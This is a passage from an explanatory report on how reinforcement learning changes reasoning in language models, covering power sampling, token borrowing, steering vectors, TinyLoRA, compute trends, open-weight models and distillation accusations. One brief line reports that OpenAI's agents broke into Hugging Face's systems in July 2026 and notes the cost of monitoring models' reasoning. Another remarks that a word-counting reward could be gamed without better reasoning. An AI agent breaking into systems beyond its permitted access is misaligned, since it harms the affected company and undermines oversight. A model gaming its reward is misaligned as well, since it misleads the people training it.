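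They compared the method with GRPO on three models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, but low temperature alone recovered 67%. The model can also recite many MATH500 problems, as described earlier, and a memorized solution is likely to have a high probability. In Karan and Du's results, power sampling's largest lead over GRPO was 59.8 points, on HumanEval with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, where GRPO training had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

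The method also requires the model to generate more tokens per answer, about 8.8 times as many as usual when answers averaged 679 tokens. This factor grows in proportion to the answer's length, so an answer of 8,793 tokens, R1's average on competition problems, would require about 114 times as many as usual. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reduces the delay by replacing the repeated rewriting with an approximation.

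*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) disputes that sharpening explains the results at all. It finds that the published samplers never converge to the power distribution and work more like a search for probable answers. Training models to match the distribution closely produced modest gains that varied from model to model. Drawing several answers and selecting one did as well or better.

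Sharpening can even change the most common answer from right to wrong, a risk that *What RL Brings to Reasoning* notes, citing *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026). In an invented example, six solutions with a probability of 10% each reach the right answer, and one with a probability of 40% reaches a wrong answer. The right answer wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. Squaring each solution's probability gives the right answer a total weight of 0.06 and the wrong answer 0.16, so the wrong answer now wins.

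### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested power sampling and several other interventions on one model, Qwen3-4B, and one set of problems, the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training the base model with GRPO, without SFT first, raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Power sampling recovered essentially none of this. It averaged about 10.9% over the 120 problems, compared with about 11.7% when the base model always chose its most likely token. It also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, to 13.1%. On MATH500 it gained 2 to 4 points with each of three base models, or 18% to 27% of the gain from training. These gains are much smaller than those Karan and Du reported, partly because the baseline here was already sampled at a fairly low temperature.

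The researchers then generated text with the base model, but took some tokens from the trained model. At each step, a program gives both models the same text and compares their most likely next tokens. If these match, the program samples the next token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it uses the trained model's token. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

The models disagreed at about 4% of positions. Borrowing at those positions raised pass@1 to 18.4%, a recovery of 90.5% (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH500, recovery was between 87% and 107% for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

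All 1,920 answers written this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so the researchers also tried forcing that word and letting the base model write the rest.

| Change to the base model | AIME pass@1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Opens with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Opens with "Alright", then uses its own likeliest token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
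| Uses the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 91% |
| A fixed rule inserts "Wait" | 4.5% | −59% |

The estimate that a single word recovers a third of the gain is imprecise, which limits its strength as evidence for elicitation. Opening with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. "Alright" may also have helped partly by stopping the base model from continuing the chat template, since in 43% of the answers it replaced "Assistant", a leftover from that template. The paper cites work by Sophie Wang and colleagues suggesting that "Alright" acts as a cue from Qwen3's training data, in which case it may bring out reasoning examples that Alibaba had already put there.

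The later replacements added another 5.2 points, more than the opening did. About 250 tokens in each answer came from the trained model, and few were the reflective words people associate with reasoning models. In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, while pauses such as "Wait", openings and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6%. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's length and close to the trained model's, because each replacement also affects everything the base model writes after it.

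Inserting reflective words by rule made the model worse. Forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.3%. Adding "Wait" seemed to help slightly in the s1 experiment, but that model had already learned from worked solutions how to continue after the word, and the program added it only when the model was about to stop. The trained Qwen3 model uses "Wait" about six times per answer, so the effect probably depends on where the word appears.

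The base model's probabilities largely predict where the two models will differ. The researchers trained a classifier on measures such as how evenly the base model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Given one position from the 10% where the models' predictions differed most and one from elsewhere, the classifier ranked the first higher about 97% of the time. But restricting power sampling to such positions left the score at 9.8%, so identifying the important positions wasn't enough to make the right choices there.

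Borrowing also avoided the loss of coverage seen in earlier experiments. After 256 attempts per problem, the trained model had solved 61.4% of the problems, the base model 61.6% and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Some successes may be lucky guesses, as before, and the combination runs two models at every step. Still, the result suggests that most of the useful choices can be borrowed without the narrowing of output that came with them.

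### Steering the activations

As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, 1,536 of them in the smallest Qwen2.5 mathematics model. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + c v

where h is the original list, v the steering vector and c its strength. The weights stay the same. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used such vectors on DeepSeek's distilled models to make behaviors such as backtracking more or less frequent.

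Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering vectors to make base models reason. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories by the activations the sentences produce. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward the reasoning model's next token. When the two models disagree on a token, the reasoning model's activations determine which category's vector to apply, a small network sets its strength, and the steered base model writes the token.

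They tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K and two sets of competition problems. For four Qwen models that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project trained by reinforcement learning, steering 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on average. For four of DeepSeek's distilled models, they report recovering about 11% of the gain, though their published results average closer to 8%. For QwQ-32B, which had SFT followed by reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 20%, close to the result for the larger distilled models.

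Both the trained vectors and the choice of category matter. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model worse, and choosing the category at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation gives it new ones. Hu and colleagues describe a study with a similar result, in which SFT and distillation produced many new attention heads, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another, while GRPO activated far fewer.

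Steering recovered 76% of the gain on average, but more on easy problems than on hard ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, it recovered 94% of the gain on GSM8K but only 60% and 49% on the competition problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it also recovered about half of the gain on the competition problems. The reconstruction therefore lacks much of what the larger models gained on harder problems. As Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the method may have failed to find suitable vectors for the distilled models, so the low figure for those models does not prove that they have new mechanisms.

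### Following features through training

Venhoff and colleagues found their categories with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. These directions, called features, often correspond to something people can recognize, such as an arithmetic sign or the start of a new step. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time, trained on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before, during and after reinforcement learning. Because the same autoencoder covers every stage, a feature means the same thing throughout, and the researchers could measure how its strength changed.

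About ten features changed substantially, most of them near the model's output. The strengthened features responded mainly to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason. They graded its answers both strictly, requiring the correct number in the right tags, and leniently, requiring only the correct number.

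| Model | Strict | Lenient | Answers with valid tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Same model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Scores under lenient grading barely differ, given the size of the test, so the paper's claim that steering recovers about 80% of the gain is mostly about the format of answers.

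A different group of features seems to be involved in the arithmetic itself. Removing it from the trained model lowered the lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features had almost no effect. But adding the arithmetic features to an untrained model raised the score by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stay active throughout an answer in the trained model but fade in the untrained one, and adding them at a fixed strength did not reproduce the sustained activity. The effect could be established only in the smallest of the three model sizes studied.

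Their evidence for elicitation includes the 29 GSM8K problems mentioned at the start, all of which the base model solved within 64 attempts. It solved them in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so the test covers problems well within its reach. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH500, though, the examples recovered only 36% of the gain from training.

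Longer training probably also improved the model's reasoning. Another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each update, brought the lenient score to 40.8%, about 11 points above the original model's. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures are consistent with a test of only 120 questions.

### Counting the changed weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% had changed. Runs with different data or algorithms changed many of the same weights, far more than chance would explain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar range and reports that supervised fine-tuning changes 85% to 95% of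 the weights.

Five percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 350 million numbers. The changes were spread over nearly every matrix and spanned almost as many independent directions as each matrix allows. Rounding may explain some of the sparsity. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. At a learning rate of one millionth, it can take about a hundred training steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

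The lower learning rate also complicates comparisons with SFT. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same mathematics questions using either GRPO or SFT on R1's solutions. SFT changed the weights much more, and it gave slightly larger gains on MATH500 but larger losses on most tests of knowledge. Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces some of them. But their learning rate for SFT was 50 times as high, because GRPO became unstable at higher rates and SFT did little at lower ones. The starting model had also already been through RLVR, which left GRPO less to add.

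Both methods changed the query and key matrices most. These matrices determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. When Rajani and colleagues used SFT to train only those matrices, the MATH500 score fell below its starting level, which suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

A more direct test is to limit how much training can change. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues, in which LoRA additions of rank 1 recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance. Even at that rank, LoRA trains about 2.5 million numbers on Qwen2.5-7B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) explains how it works. Each matrix m in the model gets a small adjustment matrix R_m, made from fixed random matrices P:

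R_m = v_1 P_1,m + v_2 P_2,m + … + v_u P_u,m

Training sets only the numbers v_1 to v_u. All the model's matrices share these numbers, so changing any one of them slightly adjusts the whole model.

A Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K with only 13 trained parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. On harder tests, including AIME, Morris and colleagues kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. This fits the idea that SFT also makes the model copy details of the teacher's text that have little to do with answering correctly.

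Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary training moves weights in almost every available direction. This is compatible with a small change being enough, because ordinary training is not designed to find the smallest change that works.

### Whether a small change rules out learning

Only 4% of the tokens were borrowed, but a complete trained model chose them. Borrowing tokens from a much stronger, unrelated model would probably also have raised the base model's score, without showing that the base model already had the stronger model's ability. Two options at each of 250 positions would give about 10^75 combinations. Many of the replacements are harmless rewordings, so far fewer choices matter, but nobody has yet found a rule that makes those choices without the trained model. Reinforcement learning may mostly teach the model to choose well at those points. The same objection applies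 to Venhoff and colleagues' steering, where the reasoning model selects the vector each time.

TinyLoRA is stronger evidence for elicitation because the trained model can be rebuilt from only the original weights, the fixed random matrices and the 13 trained numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to store much mathematics, so nearly all of what the model uses on GSM8K must already have been in its weights. The evidence from AIME is weaker, because a thousandth of the usual number of trained parameters can still store a lot of information.

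If a model already has a method but rarely uses it, changing a single number can be enough to make it use the method reliably, as in the parity example described earlier. Whether the model has gained a new ability depends on whether "ability" means having the method in its weights or using it when needed.

For people working with a public base model, finding the change takes more work than copying it. TinyLoRA still needs the rollouts and marked answers of ordinary reinforcement learning, but anyone can then copy the result, which fits in a short message. A developer also can't rely on easier interventions to predict what training will achieve. Based on power sampling, a developer would have expected Qwen3-4B to reach about 11% on AIME, but an ordinary GRPO run took it to 19%.

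## Industry evidence: how large the step has become and who can take it

DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 took about 5% as much processor time as pretraining. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis, a computing-industry research firm, still described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as "generally small", especially compared with pretraining. The firm later estimated that by the end of 2026 the two largest AI companies will be using more than half of their computing for post-training.

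### Post-training's share of computing

SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The remainder, 28% at the start and 38% at the end, presumably goes mostly to serving customers. Lambert reproduces the chart in a lecture, and its later quarters are estimates.

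Pretraining may have grown even as its share of compute fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 processors. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expected that capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 5 by the end of the year. Together, these figures imply at least a 40-fold increase. If Anthropic grew at the same rate, the two companies' pretraining would have grown about fourfold (40 × 7 / 67) and their post-training about 440-fold (40 × 55 / 5).

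These shares do not show how much computing a single model takes. Patel said a leading laboratory uses about 50% of its computing for research, 40% for serving customers and only 10% for developing the models it releases. By his account, Anthropic pretrained its Mythos model on less than 200 megawatts for about two months, and reinforcement learning used less power at any one site, though he did not say clearly whether it used less in total. Much of the 55% therefore probably goes into experiments. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose final training runs used less than half of their research and development computing.

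A few developers have given figures for individual models. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart that Ord interprets as showing that reinforcement learning used about as much computing as pretraining.

The highest figures come from Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, called Composer. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more computing for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than was used to pretrain its base model. Cursor had increased the reinforcement learning 20-fold without changing the base model.

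Cursor built Composer 2 (March 2026) from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor left this out of its announcement and confirmed it after a user found Kimi's name in the model's identifier. Lee Robinson of Cursor then said that about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. That training included further pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so post-training took less than three quarters of the total.

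| Model | Released | Later training relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | about 5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | more than 100% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | about 300%, with further pretraining |

Robinson's figure allows a rough estimate of the amount. Moonshot made K2.5 from Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as V3. Three times that is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 500 to 1,500 times the arithmetic in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. It would cost about $16 million at the price and efficiency of V3's pretraining, and probably more in practice, because reinforcement learning uses processors less efficiently.

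OpenAI seems to have relied on post-training for longer than any other lab. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and Ho and Berg thought it might have built o3 on GPT-4.1. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic, xAI and Google got significant gains from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

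### Why a training run now costs more

R1 trained mainly on problems it could answer in a single response. Developers now train models to use tools over many turns, where the model takes an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action. Lambert shows durations that Microsoft AI measured across a million rollouts from one day of a production run.

| Type of problem | Median duration | Turns |
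|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a million rollouts a day averaged an hour each, about 42,000 would be running at any moment. Long rollouts also use more memory, because the model must keep an internal record of all the earlier text.

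Grading also takes more computing than it used to. A program can check a number almost instantly, but a research report needs another language model to grade it. Safety monitoring adds more. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring models' reasoning takes extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored.

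Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, ran reinforcement learning on large open-weight models and measured how the time was spent. Some processors generated rollouts and others updated the weights. Between these two stages was the training environment. For programming tasks, this is a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can edit files and run tests, and each rollout needs at least one.

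One run used 192 Nvidia H200 processors to generate rollouts from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and another 64 to train it. To avoid waiting for the slowest rollouts, the program started more than it needed and discarded the unfinished ones once it had a full batch. It discarded 60% of those it started. Even so, the training processors sat idle 30% of the time and achieved only 10.5% of their theoretical speed. At the $2 per processor-hour used earlier for R1, the 256 processors would cost more than $12,000 a day.

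The second run used GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and went wrong because the problems were too easy. The model solved 55% of them in all 16 attempts, and GRPO gets no training signal from such problems. The training processors waited 74% of the time, and the average reward did not rise, while tool calls per rollout increased from 20 to 51. A developer therefore has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty as the model improves, and pay for longer attempts at them.

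The environments can also fail. When Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts at once on another Qwen model, some sandboxes did not start and others took an hour. They later traced this to an account limit, which the sandbox provider raised. In a fourth experiment, the program saved unfinished rollouts and resumed them after the model's weights had changed. The updated model had to continue from files that the older version had left half edited, which Chen and colleagues suspect contributed to its low success rate.

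Open-source software now handles much of this. One common method, PipelineRL, sends new weights to the generating processors while they are still producing rollouts, which reduces waiting for both the generating and the training processors. As a result, some of each rollout comes from an outdated version of the model, and training gets worse when the versions differ too much. People outside the large laboratories can run such experiments, as Chen and colleagues did, although several companies supplied them with processors, recipes and sandbox credits.

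### How far more reinforcement learning goes

Ord argues that reinforcement learning used little computing at first because developers had done so little of it, and that it scales badly. He starts from two OpenAI graphs that plot o1's AIME score against the computing used for reinforcement learning and the computing used per answer, or inference. Both graphs have logarithmic horizontal axes covering about a 100-fold range. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

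Reinforcement learning thus added about 16 points for each tenfold increase and inference added 30. To get the same gain, training has to grow by roughly the square of the inference factor:

increase in reinforcement learning ≈ (increase in inference)²

A threefold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a 100-fold increase in inference as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI graph covering o1 and o3 fits this rule. Over a 10,000-fold increase in training, the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord also compared o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning, and found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

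In the last and weakest step of his argument, Ord combines this rule with the rough exchange rate between inference and pretraining mentioned earlier, and concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Developers could still afford these gains because reinforcement learning started at such a low cost. Suppose it first costs 1% as much as pretraining. A tenfold increase brings it to 10%, which raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or about 9%. If reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. In November 2025 Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the point where the two cost the same. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before cheap scaling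 ended.

His exchange rate depends heavily on AIME, because OpenAI has published training curves for little else. Answers that lengthen during training, as R1-Zero's did, may also explain part of the small gain from extra computing. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the computing allows only 10 times as many steps. This alone would halve the slope on a logarithmic axis. Tasks where answers stay the same length would then gain more from the same increase in computing.

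An exchange rate between training and inference also does not account for abilities that more inference cannot provide. Without reinforcement learning, a model may reach a plateau where extra tokens stop helping, and the training can raise that plateau. Ord thinks the training's most important effect may be to make longer chains of thought useful, but he also sees the cost of those longer answers as the problem.

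Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied the shape of the training curve directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They used more than 400,000 processor-hours to compare training methods and found that the score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the amount of computing used, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, training reaches 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The middle of the curve looks much like Ord's straight line, since the tenfold increases just before and just after C_mid each add 41% of the possible gain, but the next tenfold increase adds only 8%.

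They found that training methods differ in their ceilings. Many of the choices researchers debate, such as how to normalize the advantages, mainly change how quickly a model approaches the ceiling. With their preferred recipe, they could fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the result at 100,000 processor-hours. R1-Zero used about as many, but on older processors.

For one model, one recipe and one set of problems, the gains therefore almost stop, which is worse than Ord's rule implies. But the curve describes performance on problems like those in the training set. A developer who adds a new kind of task, such as web research, starts a new curve, on which gains come quickly at first. This may be the best explanation for why laboratories kept increasing their spending after Ord's warning, and why so much of it goes into long tasks with tools. The spending shows only that they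 expect a return.

Scores continued to rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates a gain of around 7 points from o3 to GPT-5 and around 8 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also improved its pretraining by the time of GPT-5.5, so reinforcement learning does not account for all of the second gain.

### Building on public weights

Cursor, a well-funded company, started from a base model that Moonshot had released publicly, so it did not have to repeat the pretraining or the years of work behind it. Cursor then used about three times as much computing as the pretraining had, which few users of public weights could match.

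Other companies do this work for customers, including Applied Compute, which uses reinforcement learning to specialize open-weight models for large businesses. Its founders, Garg and Li (2025), describe in their talk *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* how they model the number of processors each part of a run needs, because a customer has to know in advance when the training will finish.

Hosted training services let customers run the training themselves. The customer supplies problems and a way to mark the answers, and the service provides the processors and software. Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is one of the best known, and Chen and colleagues found it more cost-efficient than operating their own processors.

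NVIDIA published a tutorial for another service, Prime Intellect Lab, and says setup takes about five minutes. The user trains a LoRA addition to Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. After 100 training steps, which cost less than $5 in total, the model solved 90.6% of the mathematics problems, up from 21.9%. The user can download the result, and the same procedure works for the larger Nemotron models with a one-line change.

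On a test of 32 problems, with one attempt at each, the model went from 7 correct answers to 29, which is too large a change to be luck. The training used 3,200 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, and mainly taught an already capable model to use the right tool and finish in time, rather than much new mathematics. Before training, for example, the model failed to find x when 2^8 = 4^x because it used up its five turns calling tools that did not exist and never gave an answer. NVIDIA had also turned off its reasoning mode. Such training may be exactly what a business needs. The tutorial shows how easy it has become to run reinforcement learning, but it is weak evidence of what $5 can add to a model's ability.

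A Google contest supports the same conclusion with many more participants. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the community trained Gemma to "Think" with Tunix and TPUs*, report more than 11,000 entrants and over 300 high-quality submissions. Entrants had nine hours on a small group of Google's own processors to turn a Gemma model with 1 or 2 billion parameters into a general reasoning model.

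The winning team first fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on about 33,000 examples, training only a LoRA adapter. It then used GRPO with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as a judge, which scored the reasoning against a list of criteria for each task. To fit both models on the hardware, the team ran the judge on some of the processors and trained the smaller model on the others. The second-placed team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter open-weight teacher and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The third-placed team used no judge model. Its reward counted words relevant to the problem, which takes very little computation, but a model could presumably learn to increase that count without reasoning any better.

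These recipes matter because the entrants attempted tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, while most cheap runs in 2025 had been limited to mathematics. Wei and colleagues describe the top three entries but don't give test scores. They also call the starting models non-reasoning base models, although the winners started from a version that already had instruction training. The contest shows that thousands of people could try the training step and that a few hundred could complete it well enough to impress Google's judges.

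### Learning from closed models

Many of these projects depend on a stronger model to write examples or grade answers. Providers of closed models usually forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, and most hide the raw chain of thought, which would be the most useful part for that training. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of it. Among its reasons, the company cited competitive advantage and wanting to monitor unaltered reasoning without showing it to users.

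Hiding a model's reasoning seems to protect something valuable, because a small set of full solutions was enough for s1, while final solutions alone did much less for Llama in Rahman and colleagues' work. The protection is incomplete, because a customer can ask for a detailed explanation or use the model only as a judge, as the second-placed team in Google's contest did.

In February 2026 two American companies accused Chinese developers of getting around such restrictions. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people connected with DeepSeek had disguised their access to OpenAI's models and collected outputs for distillation. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed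 about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It said that some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would partly replace the original reasoning that Claude kept hidden.

If Anthropic's figures are right, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would be a modest addition to a fine-tuning set like the one it used for R1, which had about 800,000 examples. MiniMax's 13 million would be about 16 times the size of the R1 set, although an exchange may be a single turn in a long task. Neither number measures how much of a model's ability came from Claude. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it did not publish the account records behind its claims.

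DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in its reply to the referees of its Nature paper. That reply covers R1 and its base model, but not Anthropic's allegations about later models.

The dispute matters for judging how well open developers could keep up on their own. Distillation lets a follower get close to the leader cheaply, but only while the leader sells access. If closed providers got much better at preventing distillation, or withheld their best models, followers would have to pay for more of the reinforcement learning that produced the original ability.

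### Spread or concentration

The evidence that capability is spreading includes strong open-weight models as well as inexpensive training recipes. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they judge two open-weight models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Anyone who can rent a large server can run these models. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person could download Kimi's weights, install free software and soon earn more from selling access than they spend on computing.

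The developers of such models also have little computing by American standards. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese laboratories have 100 to 200 megawatts in total, with ByteDance the exception, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. The gap in capability is not proportionate to this 25-fold to 50-fold gap in computing, which Patel thinks does not matter much at present. One reason may be that, by his figures, the final pretraining run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts, which is close to what a leading Chinese laboratory could attempt. Most of Anthropic's other computing goes into finding out what works, and a follower can learn part of that from published papers and released models.

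Patel nevertheless makes the strongest case for concentration. He says that computing costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from its models. Anthropic can spend the difference on more computing and training, and outbid companies that earn less from the same hardware. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic take about 30% of the computing added worldwide in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027, and control most of the world's usable computing by the end of 2028. He expects them to give a growing share of it to training and research.

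This would be a large change from the recent past. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. Patel also lists things that could slow the trend, including regulation, opposition to data centers, higher interest rates and companies' decisions to hold back models for safety reasons. But the technical part of his argument fits what has happened to post-training. When the step cost $294,000, a larger budget helped little, but a step that requires tens of thousands of simultaneous hour-long rollouts favors whoever has the most processors. Lambert, writing from the side of open research, similarly says that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming as inaccessible as pretraining was in early 2023, though he thinks money and commitment could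 solve this.

The gap between open and closed models is a partial test of whether concentration is already decisive. If it were, the gap should have widened sharply as post-training budgets grew. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, Epoch AI, May 2026) compared the best models of each kind on the ECI and found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, a difference too small to establish a trend.

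The four-month estimate is generous to open models because of how Edwards and Emberson defined catching up. They resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher estimated score instead would raise the average lag to six months. The lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Open developers may have tuned their models more closely to the public tests, or the public questions may have entered their training data. The same analysis found the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025, when reasoning training was new and still cheap. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch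 AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about 7 months.

The comparison also covers only released models. Patel believes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back their best models, so the gap between open models and those the leading companies use internally is probably larger than it shows. That gap matters if a company can use its unreleased model to build the next one.

Both views can therefore be right about different parts of the process. Developing the most capable models increasingly takes a budget that very few companies have, but the results appear in public weights within months. Someone with $5 or $9,000 can start from a model that Moonshot or Z.ai has already trained and adapt it to a purpose with a small training step, so they benefit from the expensive training without paying for it.

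How long this continues depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their weights. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observes that every four to six months a new open model revives the claim that open models have almost caught up with closed ones. These models were once almost always Meta's Llama models, but now they all come from China. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicts that open models will not keep up in every area and considers the long-term balance unclear, partly because it depends on who will pay for them. A company that publishes weights worth tens of millions of dollars gives its competitors the same starting point that Moonshot gave Cursor.

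## Safety tests: what the step does to refusals and dangerous capability

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. People who download a model and teach it to reason may accidentally weaken those refusals, and others may retrain it to make it dangerous. Researchers have tested both cases, and government institutes now test major open-weight models around their release.

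### Refusals after ordinary reasoning training

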